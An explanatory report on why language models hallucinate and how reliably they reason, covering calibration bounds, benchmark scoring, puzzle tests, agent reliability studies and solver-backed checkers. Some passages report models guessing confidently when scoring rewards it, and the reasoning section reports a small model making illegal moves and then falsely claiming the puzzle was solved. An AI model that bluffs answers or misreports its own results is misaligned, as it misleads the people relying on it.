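The proof covers the two ways the classifier can fail. It may accept an error because the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting task, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears there. The classifier may also reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. If the model is calibrated, it gives statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. Only a small amount of the model's probability there, at most |V|/|E|, can be on true statements, so the rest must be on errors.

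For example, a question about one person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. A model that has never seen the birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half of the sorting task, so c = 1/2. With δ = 0, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

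A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. It would give that reply a probability of 1, although people answer most questions in the training text. δ would then be large, and the bound would no longer imply any errors. Pretraining discourages such a model because it rewards matching the training text. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve the fit.

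The argument applies to any program that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it is a transformer or predicts one word at a time. Li and colleagues, by contrast, attribute hallucination mainly to models predicting likely words without understanding them. The proof's claim is narrower and more useful because it predicts which facts a base model will get wrong.

### Facts that appear only once

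Grammar and spelling follow patterns, so a model can learn them from examples. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help predict another. A model that has not seen a fact of this kind can only guess.

To estimate how often a model will meet such facts, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear exactly once, the sample probably missed many more. The share of the sample made up of items that appear once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should therefore get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

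The facts seen once are mainly a gauge of what is missing. The theorem does not show that the model will forget those particular facts. Its exact form, for N training examples of which a share s appear once, is

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability. For birthdays m is 364, so with s = 0.2, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least about 18 per cent. With only a thousand examples, the third term is larger than 2 and the bound is useless. For national capitals, which appear in the text many times, s is close to zero and the theorem predicts no particular errors. Models do rarely get them wrong.

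*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) presented an earlier version of this result that did not account for questions or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound also becomes vacuous when the training text is large enough, and that removing this limitation requires a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts. The theorem explains one type of error well but is less useful for predicting the errors of a particular chatbot.

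Missing facts also do not explain every hallucination. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, such as authors' websites and other papers' references, yet invented references are among the best-known errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of their work, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the network represents such facts poorly, and note that it is less reliable here than a database of titles built from the same text would be.

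Poor representation also makes letter counting difficult. DeepSeek-V3 receives DEEPSEEK as the fragments D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word first and counts the letters reliably.

### Why a guess pays

Post-training can move a model away from calibration, so the theorem does not imply that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. Developers could train it to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this.

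Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and the model should abstain. More generally, if a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above t. The threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of one point, 75 per cent for three points and 90 per cent for nine points.

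Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions an honest "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer with some invented details.

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model slightly ahead, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

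Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that the model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. They tested whether such scoring would favour a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The table shows how four models did on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions when the question mentioned no penalty. The percentages are calculated from the published average scores and may be off by about a point.

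| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

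Stating the penalty also made the models more cautious, but not cautious enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

This experiment shows that accuracy scores can penalise a useful safeguard, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from such scores, or whether new scoring rules would make chatbots more honest in ordinary use, where people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in an explanation that partly blames benchmarks.

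### What the impossibility proofs assume

Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, with a simple counterexample. A program could combine a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It would answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, do calculations such as 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. The program would never hallucinate if its database were correct.

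It also could not summarise a letter, answer a question phrased in an unexpected way or discuss a subject its builders had left out. Other theoretical work the researchers cite describes the same trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach the opposite conclusion using a diagonal argument like the one behind Legg's theorem on sequence prediction. They list every state of every model in some set, and every possible input. They then define a "ground truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong about at least one input, and a variation of the argument makes each wrong about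 infinitely many.

The proof makes several strong assumptions:

- Each input has exactly one correct output.
- The truth can be any function that a computer could calculate, including one constructed to defeat the models.
- The models learn only from pairs of inputs and correct outputs.

The second assumption matters most. The proof shows that each model errs in some possible world, which may not be ours. A calculator would be wrong in a world where 3 + 8 is 12, but nobody considers this a defect. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, but this doesn't show that people will ask the questions a given model gets wrong.

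They also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. The proof still applies to a model that abstains on only some questions, because any answer to a question outside the training data could be wrong in some world. It does not apply to the database, which answers only what it contains, or to the calculator, because its designers built in the rules of arithmetic. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside knowledge or symbolic reasoning, though they question how far such aids will scale.

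The proof covers any program that always gives an answer and learns only from examples, whether that program is a neural network or learns readable rules. It therefore cannot show that symbolic systems are more truthful than learned ones.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that even infinitely many errors may hardly matter in practice. Suppose a model is wrong about every input after the twentieth on a list, but the chance that a user asks the i-th input is 1/2^i. The model then errs about once in a million questions. Real questions are not distributed so conveniently, but the example shows that the number of possible errors does not determine how often they occur.

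Another proof, by Banerjee and colleagues, reduces the task of recognising hallucinations to the halting problem: deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which offers its own impossibility theorem, interprets that result as a limit on exhaustive fact-checking in real time. A model can avoid many errors without being able to check every possible statement.

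Xu and colleagues give a more practical list of problems that models must sometimes get wrong. It includes SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true, on the usual assumption that no fast general method exists. SAT is also hard for symbolic solvers, but a sound solver that runs out of time gives no answer, while a language model may confidently give a wrong one.

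### Measured rates, 2025 and 2026

Two tests can report very different hallucination rates for the same model because they divide by different totals. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a difficult test of knowledge in several fields. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at its launch, 39 per cent each, and hallucination rates of 81 and 64 per cent. Each model's two rates add up to more than 100 per cent because the hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave an answer when it didn't know the correct one.

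| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | No right or wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, gave far fewer right answers than GPT-5 but also fewer than half as many wrong ones. Only three leading models scored above zero on the test's main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

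The blog Live in the Future reports a later result for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The model answered 57 per cent of questions correctly, then the highest accuracy on the test, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer nearly nine times in ten. This result is second-hand, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. If it is correct, GPT-5.5 was wrong on a little under 40 per cent of all questions, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-5. It made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly, although it was no more likely to decline when it did not know the answer.

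Reasoning at length does not reliably help either. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones, and had more trouble declining unanswerable questions. The survey covers work up to June 2025. A few months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. (Mistakes within a chain of reasoning are a separate problem.)

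The questions in these tests are deliberately hard, so the rates are mainly evidence of what a model does when it lacks the answer. They do not measure how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use.

### What search changes

Many chatbots can now look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. A question about an obscure birthday may then be easy, because the model only has to copy the date from a page. OpenAI writes that some models get almost every SimpleQA question right, and these presumably include models that can search.

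A model that uses search can still make errors for several reasons. The search may find nothing useful, and Kalai and colleagues note that a model trained on accuracy still gains by guessing when this happens. The retrieved passage may be wrong or out of date. The model may misread the passage, which replaces an extrinsic hallucination with an intrinsic one. Search also does not help with tasks such as counting letters, where the model already has all the information it needs.

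In an early test, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that searched legal databases before answering. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of the questions. GPT-4, a general chatbot, did so more often, but some suppliers had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. One tool, Ask Practical Law AI, failed to give a complete answer to more than 60 per cent of the questions.

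These products have changed since 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The definition is still useful, because a real case cited for a point it does not support can mislead a lawyer as badly as an invented one. The miscitation may be harder to notice, since a quick search will confirm that the case exists.

Li and colleagues argue that as answers become more accurate and sound more authoritative, users may stop checking them. Their argument is conceptual and they did not measure the effect, but a tool that is wrong once in a hundred answers could plausibly do more damage than one nobody trusts.

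### Error, silence and coverage in a knowledge base

A knowledge base of legal cases can return only the cases somebody has entered, so it will not invent a citation. If it records the source of each fact, as Cyc does, a user can also check where an answer came from.

Even with sound inference, a system can give false answers when its knowledge base is wrong or out of date. Robodebt assumed steady earnings and calculated debts that people did not owe. MYCIN's rules were out of date within five years of the end of active work on the system.

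A knowledge base should give no answer when it contains nothing relevant, just as the bank's rules give none for the applicant with four missed payments. But some symbolic systems treat whatever they cannot prove as false. If nobody has recorded that Ana has a guarantor, the system concludes that she has none. This is reasonable when the records are complete, but otherwise the system turns a gap in them into a confident false statement, much as a language model does.

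Learned and symbolic systems also tend to differ in whether their errors repeat. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong birthday each time, so asking twice would have exposed the guess. A false database entry produces the same wrong answer every time, so only an outside source will reveal it. Once someone finds the entry, they can correct it for every future user.

A system's usefulness depends on how many questions it covers and how serious its errors are. In an invented example, a knowledge base covers 100 of 1,000 factual questions, and three of its entries are false. The table compares this knowledge base with a model that performs as GPT-5 did on SimpleQA, with and without the check for agreement between two answers. A right answer earns one point.

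| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | 97 | 3 | 900 | 97 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 490 | 440 | 70 | 490 | 50 | −830 |
| GPT-5 with check | 420 | 140 | 440 | 420 | 280 | 0 |

The knowledge base outscores the unchecked model once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.9 points, and the checked model once it exceeds about 2.4. Most people would prefer the language model for pub-quiz questions, but they might prefer the knowledge base for drug doses if it covers the drugs they need. A knowledge base that covered only 10 of the questions, with no errors, would outscore the checked model once the penalty exceeded about 2.9 points. Above 3 points, even a system that never answers outscores the checked model, though this threshold would be higher for a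 model that abstained more reliably.

The comparison also assumes that the question is correctly expressed in the knowledge base's formal language. A doctor who asks in ordinary English needs a program to translate the question. If a language model does this, it may make a mistake, and the knowledge base will then give a correct answer to a different question.

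## How reliably language models reason, 2022 to 2026

Language models make many errors because they lack facts, but they can also make errors when the question contains everything they need. Puzzles with fixed rules are useful for studying this second kind of error because a short program can solve them at any size without a mistake, and another program can check every move of a language model's solution.

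### A puzzle with a three-step solution

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks from peg A to peg C:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks from A to B, using this same procedure.
2. Move the largest disk from A to C.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from B to C, using this same procedure.

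The largest disk can lie under any of the others, so if the procedure works for n − 1 disks, it also works for n. It works for one disk, and therefore for any number. The procedure takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, which is 7 for three, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested language models on this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which started a heated argument about whether such models can reason at all. They mostly studied reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They chose puzzles over the usual mathematics tests because they suspected that some test questions had been in the training data. The models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, even though people had scored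 higher on the newer one.

In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one space between the colours and have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. An attempt failed if it included even one illegal move.

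On the smallest puzzles, models without a chain of thought did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both types almost always failed. This happened at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping and River Crossing, it happened on puzzles that needed far fewer moves: 24 for Checker Jumping with four checkers a side, and 11 for River Crossing with three pairs.

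The number of moves does not fully explain these failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. The same model sometimes made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, although the procedure is identical. The models' chains of thought also got shorter once the puzzles became too hard, even though they were well below the output limit.

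*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle correctly until move 23, when it illegally put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It then wrote 40 more lines of invalid moves and reported that all the disks had reached the right peg. A program that checked its own moves would have stopped at the first illegal one.

When the Apple researchers put a solution procedure in the prompt, accuracy barely changed on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. This was the most surprising result, because following a procedure should be much easier than discovering one. The result is more convincing for the Tower of Hanoi. The Checker Jumping procedure was to try possible moves and backtrack when they failed, so the model still had to search.

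### Were the tests fair?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised several objections. The clearest was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple researchers had included such puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure. In a revised version of their paper, they limited the analysis to five pairs or fewer and pointed out that the models had mostly failed starting at three pairs, which is solvable.

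Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens a move, a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. In an informal replication, one model's output included a statement that it was stopping to avoid making the list too long. But Lawsen acknowledged that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, and attributed this to models cutting their answers short. The Apple researchers replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. This is a good reply, because a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

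The third objection was that the test should not have asked for a list of moves. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The Apple researchers answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to measure how well a model carries out the steps itself. The program, which is a small symbolic system, is enough for someone who only wants the puzzle solved, but anyone who plans to let a model take hundreds of steps on its own needs to know how well it does without a program.

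Gary Marcus, who had welcomed the Apple paper, dismissed Lawsen's comment as an error-ridden joke written by AI. Claude Opus did write most of it, as Lawsen says in the comment, and Lawsen later corrected a mistake in its token calculations. But the comment is still right that the river crossings are impossible.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so the length of the answer could not be the obstacle. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together struggled from four disks on, often moving disks legally back and forth without finishing.

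In River Crossing, however, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings, but they repeat the same pattern, and nobody is ever separated from their own agent. A three-person boat can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to search for a less obvious solution.

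### Why rare errors matter in long chains

Small error rates add up in a long task, as they do in Cyc's hundred-step arguments. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a model that gets 99 per cent of its steps right would complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100).

Lawsen similarly calculates that a model with 99.99 per cent accuracy per token would write 10,000 tokens without an error about 37 per cent of the time. He uses the figure to criticise tests that leave no room for correction, since a model can correct mistakes in its reasoning. Correction helps less when a step, such as sending a payment, has consequences outside the text.

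For the same reason, a model's typical success on long tasks can be a poor guide to what people can safely delegate to it. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), describes them by time horizons, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, such as 50 or 80 per cent. If every step is equally likely to fail, the ratio of the two lengths is

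ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

If every step were equally likely to fail, an agent that completes 100-step tasks half the time would reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of up to about 32 steps, and 99 per cent only on tasks of a single step. Real tasks have easy and hard steps, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Models may also do worse than this arithmetic predicts. By 2023 researchers had found that models correctly answered questions combining two facts less often than their accuracy on each fact would suggest. A model that knew each fact 90 per cent of the time, for instance, should correctly answer 81 per cent of the combined questions, but might answer far fewer. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) recall in *LEAD* that larger models knew more of the individual facts, but the gap between expected and actual accuracy on combined questions did not shrink.

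### When asking again does not help

Pushkin and Abbé gave newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They asked for one move at a time and showed each model only the current position, so earlier mistakes could not confuse it. This mostly worked better than asking for the whole solution at once.

In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and spread evenly. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's chance of getting a move wrong never exceeded 8 per cent. A simple way to reduce such errors is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. If each answer is right 92 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 98 per cent of the time.

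In Checker Jumping, by contrast, the models got most moves right almost every time, but they got a few positions wrong more than half the time and tended to repeat the same wrong move. Suppose a model chooses the right move 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong move otherwise. A majority vote is then right only 35 per cent of the time with three answers and about 2 per cent with 101, so adding votes makes the result more repeatable but less accurate.

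The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle, with its reasoning effort set to low.

| Method | 14 checkers a side | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per move | 36% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Voting on each move | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

With voting, the model never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers a side but nearly always solved it with 16. Someone who had tested only 14 and 16 would have had no reason to expect it to fail at 15.

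When the votes on a move differ, LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's own method, has the model plan eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before. It discards plans that contradict moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. Working out what follows a move may reveal that it is wrong. But if all the votes agree, LEAD accepts the move without planning ahead, so it can miss an error that the model makes every time. The hard positions differed from model to model, so combining several models might catch some of these errors.

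With LEAD, GPT-5.2 usually solved a 323-move puzzle, whereas the models in Apple's tests had failed at 24 moves. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.2 had the strategy, fresh prompts and repeated votes to help it. Still, the puzzle sizes at which models failed in 2025 are clearly not fixed limits.

### A robot with a symbolic planner

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned system with a neurosymbolic one on a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which a simulated robot arm stacks blocks. The learned system was π0, a neural network that turns camera images and a written command directly into arm movements. The researchers trained one copy of π0 to play the whole game from a single command and another to follow instructions such as "Pick the red block". They then gave the second copy the instructions from a perfect plan.

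The neurosymbolic system used neural networks to locate the blocks and move the arm, and a symbolic planner to choose the moves. The planner had a list of possible actions, with the conditions each one required and the effects it would have, and searched for a sequence that led from the starting position to the goal. The system inferred the rules of the game from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, but people had labelled the moves and supplied information about which moves could follow which. The user also specified the start and the goal. The learned copies trained on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games, and the copy that played whole games had to infer the rules from these.

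| Task | With symbolic planner | Learned, whole game | Learned, given a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three-block game | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block game, not in the training data | 78% | 0% | 0% |

The neurosymbolic system also trained in 34 minutes, compared with more than a day and a half for each learned copy, and used about one eightieth of the energy.

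Marcus argues in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that these results vindicate the Apple paper. But the learned system seems to have struggled mainly with handling the three blocks. The three-block game takes seven moves, so per-move success rates of 87 and 99 per cent would predict whole-game rates of 38 and 93 per cent, close to the actual 34 and 95. The match may be partly luck, since many of the failed games went wrong early. But Duggan and colleagues also report that most failures came from imprecise movements, not from choosing the wrong sequence. The copy with a perfect plan won no games, so a better planner would not have solved the problem.

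The four-block game is better evidence for the planner. At an 87 per cent success rate per move, the learned system would be expected to complete the 15-move game about 12 per cent of the time, but it never did. It seemed to replay the three-block game it had learned, while the planner could work out a new sequence from the same rules.

The comparison covered one puzzle, one simulated arm and one learned model. Marcus acknowledges that the neurosymbolic system was built for this purpose and that a general system would have to determine what each task requires. Duggan and colleagues suggest that the approach suits work with explicit procedures, such as industrial assembly.

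Language models that accept images were also tested as planners. Given the rules and pictures of the start and the goal, GPT-5 produced the best possible plan in 84 per cent of 50 attempts and an invalid plan in the other 16 per cent. Two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. GPT-5 could evidently work out the game, but about one invalid plan in six would be too many for a factory.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for a wider range of tasks in simulated homes. A learned model extracts the few facts about the scene that matter for the task, and a symbolic search then finds the actions. Depending on the model, this succeeded 94.5 to 99.5 per cent of the time in one simulator and 90.3 to 97.8 per cent in another. The models succeeded far less often when they chose actions directly from images.

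### Repeated and reworded tasks

Despite these failures, language models have solved problems that require reasoning. Gemini solved river-crossing puzzles of nearly 200 steps, GPT-5 usually found the best plan from a pair of pictures, and language models have written mathematical proofs that Lean's kernel accepts. But a model that can solve a problem may not solve it every time, and most test results include only the number of tasks a model completed in one attempt.

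Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested the reliability of agents based on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 general research tasks, which required web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. The researchers ran each task five times unchanged. They also ran it with five rewordings, with tools that sometimes failed, and with changes such as different date formats.

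One measure of an AI agent's consistency gives it a score of (2p − 1)² on each task, where p is the share of attempts in which it completes the task, and averages the scores over all tasks. An agent that always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 20 has a consistency of 1. An agent that completes each task in four out of five attempts also succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but its consistency is only 0.36. The first agent is much easier to use, because people can learn which tasks to give it.

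Consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed tasks they had completed in another run. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and very little in the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

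Agents had more difficulty with reworded instructions than with broken tools. Most handled tool errors well, but some did noticeably worse when "cancel my subscription" became something like "end my plan". The newest models were modestly better at handling rewording and better at estimating their overall chance of success. On the research tasks, however, they had not clearly improved at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which people need to know to decide what to check.

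The newest agents also broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

The study covers only two sets of tasks and one agent setup for each, so other agents might be more reliable. Faulty tests can also make agents look worse than they are. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the original 50 customer service tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

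### Repeatable but wrong

A high consistency score does not mean that an agent performs well. Under the formula above, an agent that failed every task in every run would score a perfect 1, the same as one that always succeeded.

Making a model less random can even make it less accurate. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely one. Critics had suggested that random choices caused the failures in Apple's long puzzles, so Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 again at zero. It failed the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which it had solved 18 per cent of the time with some randomness, and Blocks World with four blocks, which it had solved 44 per cent of the time. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, always choosing it means the model can't get the right answer by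 luck.

A temperature of zero does not guarantee the same output every time. Rabanser and colleagues used it on every model that supported it, but the results still varied because the order in which computers add rounded numbers can change with the load on the server. An ordinary program for the Tower of Hanoi gives the same moves every time, but this does not show that the moves are legal. The evidence for that is the proof that the procedure works for any number of disks.

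## Language models joined to proof checkers, 2023 to 2026

Several groups have combined a language model with a checking program for use in mathematics, software and customer service. The model proposes an answer or a proof, and the checker, a much smaller program that people have good reason to trust, accepts or rejects it. The model can therefore be useful even if it sometimes takes invalid steps. If the checker is sound, nobody has to understand or trust the model.

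Joining a language model to a proof checker works because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. If a model finds a valid proof of a theorem in one of every hundred attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid proof in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99 per cent, and the checker will identify it. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, as some models did in the Checker Jumping puzzle, the checker will reject every attempt.

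A second language model would be a poor substitute for the checker. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining learned proposers with symbolic checkers, warns that even strong learned judges accept wrong answers too often. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a language model, asked whether 206 programs met their specifications, gave a verdict on every program and rejected 76 per cent of them, many wrongly, without producing anything that a person could check. A conventional symbolic verifier could prove only 2 per cent of the programs correct, even after an AI agent had filled in the annotations it needed. One reason was that nobody had formally described the environment the programs ran in.

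### From a refund policy to a solver

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, including AWS vice president Byron Cook) makes the commercial case for this division of labour. Firms in finance, health care and law already write their policies largely as conditions, for example that passengers get a refund if the airline cancels their flight. Logic handles such rules well, and other people can verify the results, but solvers can't read English, and the language models that can read it offer no guarantees. AWS therefore uses language models to translate the policies into logic and an SMT solver to reason about them, in a service called Automated Reasoning checks that it made generally available in August 2025.

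A company uploads its policy document, and a language model translates it piece by piece into variables and logical rules. The service merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Staff can then read the rules in simple English, test them on sample questions and correct them.

Take an invented shop that gives refunds within 30 days of purchase if the product is unopened. The service might create the variables "days", "unopened" and "refund", and one rule:

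refund = (days ≤ 30) and unopened.

Even this rule involves choosing to assume that other customers get no refund. The policy doesn't strictly say so, but without that assumption the solver could never show that a promise of a refund was wrong.

When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the exchange into the same variables. The premises, P, describe the customer's situation, and the conclusion, C, is what the chatbot claimed. If M is the set of policy rules, the solver returns one of four verdicts:

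- Impossible: P contradicts M.
- Invalid: M and P imply that C is false.
- Valid: M and P imply C.
- Satisfiable: M and P leave C open.

Suppose the chatbot promises a refund to three customers.

| Customer's situation | Translation of the premises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bought 45 days ago, unopened | days = 45, unopened | Invalid |
| Bought 10 days ago, condition not mentioned | days = 10 | Satisfiable |
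| Bought 10 days ago, "barely used" | days = 10, unopened | Valid |

The solver catches the first error because 45 is more than 30. In the second case, it gives one scenario where the promise holds and one where it fails. The chatbot can use these scenarios to change its answer to "Yes, if you haven't opened it", which is Valid.

The third customer has opened the product and should not get a refund, but the translation changed "barely used" to "unopened". The solver then correctly proved that a customer with an unopened product qualifies for a refund.

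To reduce such errors, the service has three language models translate each exchange and, by default, gives a verdict only if all three translations agree in meaning. A single differing translation would have stopped the approval. If each model misread "barely used" 10 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all three would misread it once in a thousand cases. But models trained on similar text may well make the same mistake.

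The English descriptions of the variables also affect the translation. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* gives the example of a variable for full-time work described only as "works more than 20 hours per week". The service might not apply it when an employee writes "I'm full-time", so AWS recommends adding that phrase to the description. Because a language model reads these descriptions, a poor one can change the verdict, whereas a misleading label in MYCIN could confuse a reader but didn't change the program's conclusions.

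### An answer that two language models got wrong

An and colleagues illustrate the solver's advantage with a park's admission prices. Low-season admission is $37.50. Seniors get 40 per cent off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10 per cent tax. A chatbot tells a senior citizen with $35.40 that this isn't enough for a low-season visit, which costs (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75.

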